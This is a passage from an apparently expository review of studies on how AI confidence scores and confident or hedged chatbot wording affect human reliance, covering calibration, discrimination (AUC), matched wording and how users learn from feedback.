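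Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so a label's effect can't be separated from the effect of its puzzle, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. They also kept wrong and miscalibrated advice out of the first three puzzles so that participants would not lose faith in the system at once, which means that the miscalibrated items came later on average. One result in the table suggests that the puzzles mattered. Wrong advice was less persuasive with a medium label than with a low one, the opposite of what we would expect if the label alone drove acceptance, although the two intervals overlap and the difference may be due to chance. The narrow intervals around the accuracy gains don't rule out an effect of the puzzles, because they reflect the large number of people and not the small number of puzzles.

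Participants also rated the AI's advice as slightly more useful on the calibrated items (2.21 versus 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 4). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness without being able to say so. A simpler explanation is that people can often check a proposed answer to a logic puzzle. Someone who sees that a confident answer doesn't work will find it useless without having any sense of the system's calibration. The confidence label made a bigger difference, with ratings of 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

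### Wrong level or poor discrimination

In the city experiment, the whole range of scores moved up or down. The puzzle experiment studied a different fault, a failure of discrimination, in which the labels barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers's model in *Beyond Accuracy* lets us compare how much damage each fault can do.

In the model, the AI is right with probability $\theta$. Its scores, converted to log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, written logit), follow one bell curve when it is right and another, lower one when it is wrong. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is $d$. It measures discrimination, and it converts to the AUC through $\text{AUC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A user who is right with probability $c$ keeps their own answer when the AI's score is below some switch point and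 accepts the AI's answer when it is above. The best switch point is the score at which the AI is right exactly as often as the user. With that switch point the user's final accuracy is

$$c\,\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{\text{logit}(c) - \text{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}.$$

$\Phi(r)$ is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and $\Phi(r+d)$ is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first term covers questions where the user keeps their own answer, which is right with probability $c$. The second covers questions where the user accepts the AI's answer and it is right.

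The formula doesn't include the average level of the scores, because this user corrects for miscalibration. A user who takes scores at face value switches to the AI's answer whenever the displayed score exceeds their own confidence. If the display is overconfident, they accept some advice that is less likely to be right than their own answer. The table applies the model to both kinds of user, with the user right 65% of the time and the AI 70%, close to the accuracies in the city experiment. The overconfident display shows a true 70% as 80%, and the underconfident one shows it as 60%. Each display shifts all its other scores by the same amount in log-odds.

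| AUC of the scores | Calibrated display | Overconfident, at face value | Underconfident, at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 0.76 | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.89 | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The user's accuracy changes by at least 11 points down a column but by at most about 1 point across a row, except in the top row. There, the AI shows the same score every time, and the user ignores the AI altogether when that score is underconfident.

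Taking false scores at face value can greatly increase over-reliance but hardly affect the quality of decisions. In the middle row, overconfidence makes the user accept 61% of the AI's wrong answers instead of 39%, a far bigger rise in over-reliance than Li and colleagues measured. But it also makes the user accept 90% of its right answers instead of 77%. Out of every 100 questions, the user accepts the AI's answer on about 16 more. The AI is right on nine of those, and the user alone would have been right on ten. The difference is small because the extra acceptances all fall on questions where the AI's true chance of being right is only a little below the user's own.

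A wrong average score still does serious harm when the error is large and the AI is worse than its user. For example, a weaker AI might be right half of the time, show an average score of 80%, and have an AUC of 0.76. A person who is right 75% of the time alone would reach 76% by using this AI's scores correctly, but would fall to 69% by taking them at face value. The model's assumptions are also optimistic. It gives the user the same confidence on every question, assumes that this confidence is accurate, and treats the errors of user and AI as independent.

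Li and colleagues found that an overconfident AI reduced participants' accuracy by almost 5 points, whereas the model predicts a loss of about 1 point. The loss was larger because participants accepted more wrong advice without accepting more right advice to make up for it. Chance may explain part of the difference. Individual gains in their second experiment had standard deviations of 7 to 8 points, and if gains in the first varied similarly, the true loss could be anywhere between about 1 and 8 points.

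The scores in that experiment may also have done little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the variation in single scores was unrelated to whether the AI was right, answers shown at 85% were right no more often than those shown at 55%, and even the "calibrated" AI was calibrated only on average. In any display, scores that vary without this power to discriminate must be wrong at most levels, because the true rate is the same at all of them. No adjustment that keeps the scores varying can calibrate them.

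The puzzle experiment illustrates how much such scores can reduce accuracy. This calculation assumes that the AI was right on half of its answers regardless of the label, and that high and low labels were equally common. A participant who accepted every high-confidence answer and rejected every low-confidence one would be right 50% of the time when the label was high and 26% when it was low, or 38% overall. A participant who ignored the labels and always took the AI's answer would be right 50% of the time, which is 12 percentage points higher.

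### How much discrimination real systems have

Li and Steyvers measured the AUC of a range of language models and image classifiers on standard tests. AUC varied widely, particularly among the language models, and more accurate models did not always discriminate better. A less accurate AI with better discrimination can therefore be a better assistant than a more accurate one, which they call an inversion scenario. This cannot happen to users who know nothing about the subject, because they should accept every answer, so the most accurate AI is always best for them.

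Li and Steyvers tested the formula on existing data in a companion paper, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025). In an earlier project, 145 people had classified about 200 distorted photographs each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Li and Steyvers combined those answers with the answers of 20 versions of five image classifiers, making 4,000 simulated pairs. For each photograph, a computer replaced each confidence rating with the actual accuracy at that rating and took the answer with the higher accuracy. The pairs' accuracy correlated at 0.92 with the formula's predictions. The correlation was the same when the researchers swapped the roles of person and machine, and better discrimination by the person also improved the result.

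These simulations show what a pair could achieve if the person knew all the true rates, because the computer had already corrected every miscalibrated rating. No one saw a classifier's score or had to decide how to use it. The experiment with coloured dots described earlier is better evidence about people, but its participants had feedback and could learn how reliable the scores were. People without feedback may benefit less from good discrimination, because they don't know where the switch point should be.

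Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that measures of discrimination will be important for deciding when to trust an AI. They note that users often trust an AI more when it gives high confidence ratings, even if its information is inaccurate. Giving priority to discrimination seems right, but developers can also correct the level of the scores. Remapping the scores usually leaves their order, and so their discrimination, unchanged. It takes little effort and removes the cases in which scores that are far too high or too low do real harm.

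### Evidence from people at work

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks with nothing at stake. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) studied 780 employed adults in Türkiye, in jobs such as procurement, warehousing, transport and management. Each person was given 24 workplace scenarios, such as choosing a supplier or planning staff schedules. In each scenario, they made a first decision, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The recommendation was wrong in 12 scenarios, and the AI expressed high confidence in 12 of the 24.

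Mizrak and colleagues expected wrong advice to do more damage when the AI was confident than when it was hesitant, but they concluded that the data did not support this hypothesis. When the AI was wrong, 40.4% of final decisions were correct if it was confident and 45.1% if it was hesitant, a small difference in the expected direction. In the main statistical model, which adjusted for other features of the scenarios and for the participants' abilities, the interaction between the correctness of the advice and its confidence had a p-value of 0.066.

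The estimated effect behind that p-value went in the opposite direction from the hypothesis, so the result isn't a near miss in the hypothesis's favour. If confidence makes people follow advice, it should help them when the advice is right and hurt them when it is wrong, so right advice should have a bigger advantage over wrong advice in the high-confidence scenarios. The estimated interaction was negative (odds ratio 0.31, 95% interval 0.09 to 1.09), meaning that the advantage was smaller in those scenarios. After the adjustments, the result is, if anything, evidence against the idea that confidence steers people.

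This result is weak evidence either way, because the design could not isolate the effect of confidence. Each scenario had a fixed level of confidence, so the confident and hesitant advice concerned different problems, which ranged in difficulty from 18% to 82% correct. With only about half a dozen scenarios of each kind, a single one that was 30 points harder than the rest could produce a gap of 5 points in the averages. The 780 participants give precise estimates for these particular scenarios, but for a question about confidence in general, the effective sample size is closer to 24. Mizrak and colleagues accounted for this in their test, which is one reason the interval is wide despite the large number of participants.

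Participants who did better on the assessment as a whole were not reliably better at resisting confident wrong advice, and the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. When the advice was wrong, participants rated their confidence in their own final decisions at 56% on average if the AI was hesitant and 63% if it was confident, although they were right slightly less often in the second case. This is consistent with people taking on some of the AI's confidence, but the same doubts about the scenarios apply.

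Fregosi and colleagues mention earlier studies in medicine of how confidence expressed in numbers and words affects clinicians' willingness to rely on a system, and of how the presentation of uncertainty affects reliance in the diagnosis of medical images. They point out that researchers in this area typically assume the confidence is well calibrated when they draw conclusions, which leaves open what happens when it isn't.

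In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading explanations from an AI significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having no explanation. This resembles the city experiment, where the overconfident AI's persuasive wrong advice did harm and its right advice did not compensate for it. But Teng and colleagues varied the content of the explanations, not a confidence score, and a plausible false argument gives a student more ways to go wrong than a false percentage does. Their participants were also novices. Experienced doctors may have better grounds for rejecting a wrong suggestion, but they also make more correct first diagnoses that a wrong suggestion could overturn.

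## How confident or hedged wording changes reliance on chatbot answers

Chatbots seldom state their confidence as a percentage, so readers have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. Asked for the capital of Palau, a chatbot may write "It's Ngerulmud", "I'm certain it's Ngerulmud" or "I think it's Ngerulmud". Linguists call phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I think" epistemic markers. Markers of certainty are strengtheners, and markers of doubt are weakeners or hedges. An answer with no marker is a plain statement.

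In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, the researchers chose the confidence labels, whereas a chatbot generates confident or hedged wording the same way it generates the rest of its text. The model also has an internal confidence, the probability it computes for its own answer, but its wording may not match that probability.

### How closely the wording tracks accuracy

Chatbots in 2023 rarely expressed their level of confidence unless asked. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2, 284 questions from MMLU, a standard set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. With an ordinary prompt, no more than about 5% of answers contained an epistemic marker, meaning wording that expresses certainty or doubt. When the researchers asked the models to express their certainty, reason step by step, or do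 both, 20% of answers contained a strengthener (wording that expresses certainty) and 14% a weakener (wording that expresses doubt). Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for a random guess. The wording was somewhat informative, but a reader who accepted every answer with a strengthener would have been wrong almost half of the time.

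GPT-4o did better a year later. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked it about 7,500 MMLU questions three times in each of five languages. Every prompt contained ten sample answers, five confident and five hedged, so that the model would express some degree of certainty. Native or advanced speakers then rated how certain each expression sounded. Answers that GPT-4o worded with near-absolute certainty were wrong 15% of the time on average, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. In English, GPT-4o was right 81% of the time overall and only about 89% of the time when it sounded most certain. Two Llama 3.1 models were wrong in 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers, and were no more accurate when they sounded sure than when they hedged.

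Rathi and colleagues collected the GPT-4o answers between September 2024 and February 2025, so the 15% describes an old model. Work from 2026 has mostly used open models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six of them (a small and a large version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) how confident they were in each option of every MMLU question, one option at a time. The models chose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced numbers. The expected calibration error averaged 0.50 across the six models. This test is harsher than the one Rathi and colleagues used, because three of every four options are wrong, and a model that replied "very high" every time would have an error of 0.75. An error of 0.50 still means that the models endorsed many wrong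 answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also presented the same answers either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. With the verbal scale, the models' confidence was on average 27 points higher when the answer was in their own reply, which the researchers call an ownership bias. This bias affects normal chatbot use, in which the model comments on what it has just written.

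The confidence figures that models write in their answers have similar faults. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and o1, on newly generated yes-or-no reasoning questions. The models overestimated their own accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points, while people answering the same kind of question were right 66% of the time and estimated 70%. Cacioli's preprint *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an extreme case in the small model Gemma 3 4B. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of 1,000 trivia questions, of which it got 57% right, and its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.55). A simple classifier that Cacioli trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.81 on the same questions,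 so the activations held a good deal of information about correctness that was almost entirely missing from the stated confidence.

Training may be part of the cause. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues tested one open reward model and found average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. In the human comparisons used to train it, people did not particularly favor strengtheners, but they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Such training would discourage a chatbot from hedging even if nobody involved wanted it to sound overconfident.

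None of these measurements covers the leading chatbots of late 2026, and nearly all come from prompts that asked the model to express its confidence, which ordinary users rarely do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models communicate risk, similarly criticizes earlier evaluations for often covering few models. These measurements show that verbal confidence has been unreliable in every model family tested, but they don't give an error rate for a current product's confident answers.

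### Reliance on answers that sound certain

Zhou and colleagues next tested whether people act on such markers. They gave 25 people in the United States 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries, so that few would know the answers. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and said whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They said they would rely on the AI for nearly 90% of the openings with strengtheners and look the answer up for about 90% of those with weakeners.

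They also relied on nearly 90% of the plain statements. This result matters more for ordinary use than the other two because chatbots mostly produce plain statements. People can treat an answer as certain without reading "I'm 100% certain," so a chatbot that never comments on its own reliability in effect presents every answer as certain.

These participants never saw an answer, so they could not accept a wrong one. Another 25 people played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's full answer, decided whether to rely on it or look it up, and then learned whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. In the first 20 rounds, participants relied on Marvin's five wrong answers with strengtheners 73% of the time. They relied on the answers with weakeners, all of which were also wrong, only 9% of the time.

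Zhou and colleagues describe these participants as overreliant, but under the game's scoring, relying on Marvin's confident answers was the better choice on average. About two-thirds of the confident answers in those rounds were right, so relying on every one would have gained a third of a point per answer on average, while looking them up would have gained nothing.

Participants could also tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent by their content. They relied on 81% of all strengthened answers and 73% of the wrong ones, which implies about 85% of the right ones. The wrong answer was always the country's largest city that isn't the capital, and some people will have recognised it. Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless respondents, a reasonable precaution that probably made the remaining group look more attentive to wording than people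 generally are.

### Reliance in other languages

Rathi and colleagues ran a similar test with bilingual speakers, using a method from *Rel-A.I* (2024), a later paper by Zhou and others. Rathi's team recruited 45 people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person judged 30 openings in that language and 30 in English, so the study could compare the same people's judgments in both languages.

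| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded openings that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| The two rates multiplied ("overreliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, with weakeners in 59% of its Japanese answers, which matches how Japanese speakers write. Even so, the bilingual participants relied more on every kind of marker, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. Readers seem to discount hedging when it is a matter of politeness or habit. If a chatbot hedged on everything in English, readers might discount its hedges too, although this experiment did not test that.

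Participants saw only the openings of answers, so the bottom row of the table does not measure how often people accepted errors. The multiplication also assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers that sound certain, and the figures of roughly 85% and 73% from the earlier game suggest that they don't quite. The reliance rates also vary between experiments with much the same task. English speakers relied on nearly 90% of strengtheners in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues but on 66% in this one, so the sample of people and the choice of phrases evidently matter a lot.

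### What a hedge does when it carries no information

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied a more realistic situation with a larger sample in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources, and a fourth worked without the AI. Everyone could use any other resource. The AI was right on four of the eight questions. One group saw answers with no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." on half of the answers, and the third saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...".

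In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the AI's answers, agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the higher accuracy to participants accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The hedges therefore changed behaviour as well as opinion. The experiment measured behaviour as agreement with the AI because participants did not give an answer before seeing the AI's.

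The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This does not show that first-person hedges have a stronger effect, since one effect can be significant and another not without a reliable difference between them. A stronger effect is still plausible, because "I'm not sure" places the doubt in the system, whereas "there is uncertainty" could mean that medical science has no firm answer, which gives a reader less reason to look elsewhere. Kim and colleagues took the contrast from marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found first-person hedges more persuasive than impersonal ones. In the medical task, the first-person hedges were, if anything, less persuasive.

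Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random to collect enough data on both right and wrong answers, with and without a hedge. A hedged answer was therefore no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, so the hedges must have helped by prompting people to think or check. Checking helped because the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss.

With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could make people's answers less accurate. Suppose that people who check for themselves get 70% of such questions right. If the AI is right half of the time, a hedge that leads someone to check instead of accepting its answer raises their chance of being right by 20 points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same choice lowers it by 20 points. The finding that hedges reduce acceptance of wrong advice should therefore carry over to better systems, but the finding that they improve accuracy may not, unless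 the hedges appear mainly on wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues had participants answer a yes-or-no question, showed them a model's answer, and then let them revise both their answer and their confidence in it. Some participants also saw the model's stated confidence as a percentage. Seeing the model's answer, with or without the percentage, raised accuracy by between 5.6 and 7 points. The percentage brought no significant further gain in accuracy, but overconfidence in final answers rose by 7.6 points among people who saw it, compared with 4.2 points among those who saw only the answer. The stated confidence changed how sure people were without reliably changing what they chose, which can still do harm when the next step depends on certainty, such as deciding how much money to commit.

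### How sure readers are of an ordinary explanation

A typical chatbot reply contains an explanation, which may persuade readers even without wording that signals confidence or doubt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in such replies with the model's internal confidence. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o for short-answer trivia questions.

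For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as its next output, and rescaled them to add up to one. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the rescaled probability of "true". Then they asked the model to explain its answer. 122 people each read 40 of these explanations and estimated the chance that the answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

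Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence on the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap, and the difference in expected calibration error the calibration gap. The calibration gap was wide for GPT-3.5 (0.26 for readers, 0.10 for the model) and PaLM2 (0.29 and 0.15), but small for GPT-4o (0.17 and 0.14). The GPT-4o errors were in opposite directions, however, because the model's internal confidence was somewhat too low and its readers tended to be too sure. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at judging the answers.

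The choice of questions exaggerates some of the readers' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that high and low internal confidence were about equally common, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o was right on 85% of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so a reader who judged it by its usual performance would have looked overconfident without making any real mistake. This doesn't explain the results for PaLM2, which scored 50% on the selected questions and 51% on the full set, or why readers in all three groups were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

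Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a model with fairly good internal confidence writes explanations that don't reflect it. Training on human preferences may favour long and convincing explanations. And once a model has chosen an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer. The ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found two years later is consistent with the second hypothesis, although it concerns confidence ratings rather than explanations.

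### Matching the wording to internal confidence

If readers can't see the model's internal confidence, a developer could make the wording reflect it. Steyvers and colleagues used a second experiment to estimate the effect.

The researchers first asked the models to explain why they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of each answer, so that every reply opened with one of those phrases. Each reply came in three lengths: a full explanation with a median of 64 to 115 words, a short one of 24 to 34 words, and a bare sentence of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". A new group of 179 people each rated 40 answers, each shown in one of the nine versions. At this stage the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, and the same answer carried "I am sure" for some readers and "I am not sure" for others.

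Readers' estimates that an answer was correct were lowest for "not sure", higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure", with overwhelming statistical evidence in all three groups. Readers also rated long explanations higher than short ones, and short ones higher than bare sentences. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare sentences, with moderate evidence that there was no real difference. Length therefore acts as a separate confidence cue that raises belief in both right and wrong answers. A chatbot that gives a full explanation to be helpful may also make its errors more credible.

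Steyvers and colleagues then worked out which version each answer should have had. With $p$ for the model's internal confidence and two thresholds $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the rule was

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \leq \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \leq \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2. \end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so the matching phrase for an answer with an internal confidence of 70% was "somewhat sure". The researchers kept the ratings from people who had happened to see that answer with that phrase and discarded those from people who saw it with either of the other two, which would leave about a third of the ratings. They used the remaining ratings to calculate how well readers would have judged a model whose wording always matched its internal confidence.

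| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| **AUC** (higher is better) | | | |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
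| Model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Matching closed about two-thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half of it for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM2. These are large gains for a change of a few words, but they are somewhat inflated because Steyvers and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same ratings they then reported. When they averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20. Readers still did better than with ordinary explanations, but the improvement was only a little over half as large.

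Another weakness of the method is that the prompts changed more than the tone. A model that has to explain why it isn't sure will produce arguments against its answer. In one physics example, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure of answer A, gave a reason, and then wrote that the correct answer was D. A reader who then doubted A was responding to the contradiction rather than the hedge. To check whether the result depended on this prompt, Steyvers and colleagues had the two multiple-choice models rewrite their ordinary explanations in a more or less certain tone, and showed these to 81 other people. After the same matching procedure, the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.69, about as good as before or better.

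People's decisions did not improve along with their ratings. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose answers themselves, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers but not find better ones. In the capitals game, where people could look an answer up instead, wording that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones led to the better choice in 97% of rounds. Matched wording is therefore likely to help most where readers know the subject or can check the answer, though nobody in these experiments used a chatbot with matched wording and could also check its answers.

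### When internal confidence is itself wrong

Matching a chatbot's wording to its internal confidence helps only if that confidence is accurate, and in many chatbots it is not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Much like Steyvers and colleagues, they measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. The average calibration error was 0.06 before tuning and 0.22 after it, with the tuned models tested in their usual chat format. Gemma 3 4B's error rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

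If a model is equally overconfident on every kind of question, a developer can correct its wording much like a numerical score, by reserving "I am sure" for higher values of internal confidence. The tuned thresholds in the study by Steyvers and colleagues partly made this correction. When GPT-4o's wording was matched to its internal confidence, readers ended up better calibrated than that internal confidence had been. To make the correction, a developer needs test questions that have known answers and resemble what users will ask.

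An error confined to one kind of question is much harder to deal with. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions. On the 900 about familiar topics, its internal confidence works well. It is high on 600, of which 560 are right, and low on 300, of which 150 are right. The other 100 questions are about drug interactions. Its confidence is high on all of them, but only 60 answers are right.

At first the chatbot states its answers plainly, and users accept 80% of them whatever the question. The developer then matches the wording to the chatbot's internal confidence, so that it says "I'm sure" when confidence is high and "I'm not sure" when it is low. New users accept 90% of the "sure" answers and 50% of the "not sure" answers. After some months they notice that the wording is informative, and accept 95% of the "sure" answers and 30% of the "not sure" answers.

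| | Wrong answers accepted, familiar topics (of 190) | Wrong answers accepted, drug interactions (of 40) | Right answers rejected (of 770) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 152 | 32 | 154 |
| Matched wording, new users | 111 | 36 | 137 |
| Matched wording, experienced users | 83 | 38 | 136 |

Overall, matching reduces the number of wrong answers users accept from 184 to 121, and users also reject fewer right answers. On questions about drug interactions, however, matching leads users to accept more wrong answers, and the users who have learned most about the wording accept the most. With experienced users, matching would increase the total number of accepted errors only if more than about 56% of all questions concerned drug interactions.

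These users have judged the phrase correctly overall. Of the 700 answers marked "I'm sure", 620 (89%) are right, and someone who had kept careful records would trust it just as much. A nurse who is right about drug interactions 75% of the time would reasonably defer to a source that is right 89% of the time, but on drug interactions its "I'm sure" answers are right only 60% of the time. To avoid this mistake, she would need to keep separate records for each topic. The developer would also need to check each topic separately, because an overall calibration test would show little wrong.

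Cacioli's work on Gemma 3 4B shows that a model's stated confidence can become more informative while remaining badly calibrated. He had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times, then retrained it to state a confidence that reflected how many of the ten answers were right. On new questions, its stated confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones far better, with the AUC rising from 0.55 to 0.77. But the model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and the answers marked 95% were right only 77% of the time. The new numbers would therefore help users judge which answers were more likely to be right, but users who took the 95% literally would trust those answers too much. The result is provisional because the pre-registered version of the training failed, this one came from a later change to the procedure, and the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

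Researchers have tested most of the steps in the drug-interaction example separately. Steyvers and colleagues showed that wording changes how likely readers think an answer is to be right, and their simulation shows that matched wording improves those judgments. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the miscalibration of internal confidence, although their averages don't show which topics are worst. Zhou and colleagues tested whether people rely more on wording that has proved reliable, in a small experiment. Among 25 people who got feedback and always saw accurate markers, reliance on strengtheners rose from 94% in the early rounds to 99% after about 20 rounds, and reliance on weakeners fell from 7% to about 1%.

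We infer that users would carry this trust over to a topic where the wording is unreliable, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. They put their confidently worded errors in the first 20 rounds, before participants had any reason to think the wording reliable. A test would let people use a chatbot with reliable wording for a while, then have them ask it about something on which its internal confidence is wrong.

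## How fast users learn from feedback that confidence is miscalibrated

A user who knows how often an AI is right at each confidence score can correct for miscalibration without the developer's help. To learn those rates, the user has to find out whether the AI's answers were right. Even someone who keeps perfect records needs many outcomes to distinguish a gap between confidence and accuracy from chance, and most people don't make full use of the outcomes they see.

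### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose an AI displays 80% confidence in its answers but is right only 70% of the time. The share of right answers a user sees varies by chance, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers and $p$ is the true accuracy. After ten answers the standard error is 14.5 percentage points, so the user could easily see no gap between confidence and accuracy, or one twice as large as the real 10-point gap.

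A common statistical standard is an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a test at the 5% significance level. For a gap of $g$, that takes about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times p(1-p)}{g^2}$$

answers with known outcomes. The 7.84 is the square of 2.8, which is the sum of 1.96 standard errors for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection.

| Gap between confidence and accuracy | Outcomes needed when the AI is right 70% of the time |
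|---|---|
| 5 points | 659 |
| 10 points | 165 |
| 15 points | 73 |
| 20 points | 41 |
| 25 points | 26 |

The formula is approximate, and it overestimates how many outcomes users need to see when the displayed confidence is near 100%. If an AI shows 95% and is right 70% of the time, an exact calculation gives 13 outcomes instead of 26, because a source that is right 95% of the time would be very unlikely to make three errors in 13 answers. A 10-point gap takes much longer to detect. For an AI that shows 80% and is right 70% of the time, a more careful calculation still gives about 140 outcomes.

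All these numbers are for a single confidence score, so someone who wants to check the AI's 60%, 80% and 95% scores separately needs enough outcomes at each. Even with feedback, the ten practice photographs in the city experiment would have been far too few to reveal a 10-point error.

People can reasonably act on less evidence than a significance test requires. Twelve right answers out of 20 are about five times as likely from a source that is right 70% of the time as from one that is right 80% of the time. It is reasonable for a user who sees that record to start treating a displayed confidence of 80% as something lower, even though the result could still be due to chance.

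### What people learned in 50 trials

Li and Steyvers gave people much clearer evidence. In their experiment with equal numbers of coloured dots, 200 participants each judged 50 answers from one of four AIs. After every judgement, they learned whether it was correct and earned one cent if it was. Each AI was right half of the time, so participants who ignored its confidence score could expect to judge only half of the answers correctly.

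The four AIs showed different scores. The table gives each one's typical score for right and wrong answers, along with the accuracy of participants' judgements at the start and end.

| AI | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
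| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Overconfidence misled people at first, but by the end they did as well as the people with the standard AI. In the first ten trials, they called 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers "Correct". In the last ten, they did so for 19% of its wrong answers and recognised 92% of its right ones. They had learned to require a higher confidence score before accepting an answer, rather than to distrust everything the AI produced.

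Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the group that saw it got 60% or fewer of their judgements right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, these participants gave almost no weight to the score. They had stopped taking high confidence as a sign of a right answer but hadn't learned that it signalled a wrong one.

The scores in this experiment were unusually easy to learn from. Their AUC was above 0.99, and an ideal observer who knew the best cut-off would have judged 97% of the answers correctly. By comparison, the internal confidence of the chatbots that Steyvers and colleagues tested had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. If an AI is right half of the time and its scores have an AUC of 0.76, even the best cut-off gives only about 69% accuracy. Users of such a system would gain less from learning the cut-off, and they would more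 often misjudge an answer even when they applied it correctly.

### A model of the learning

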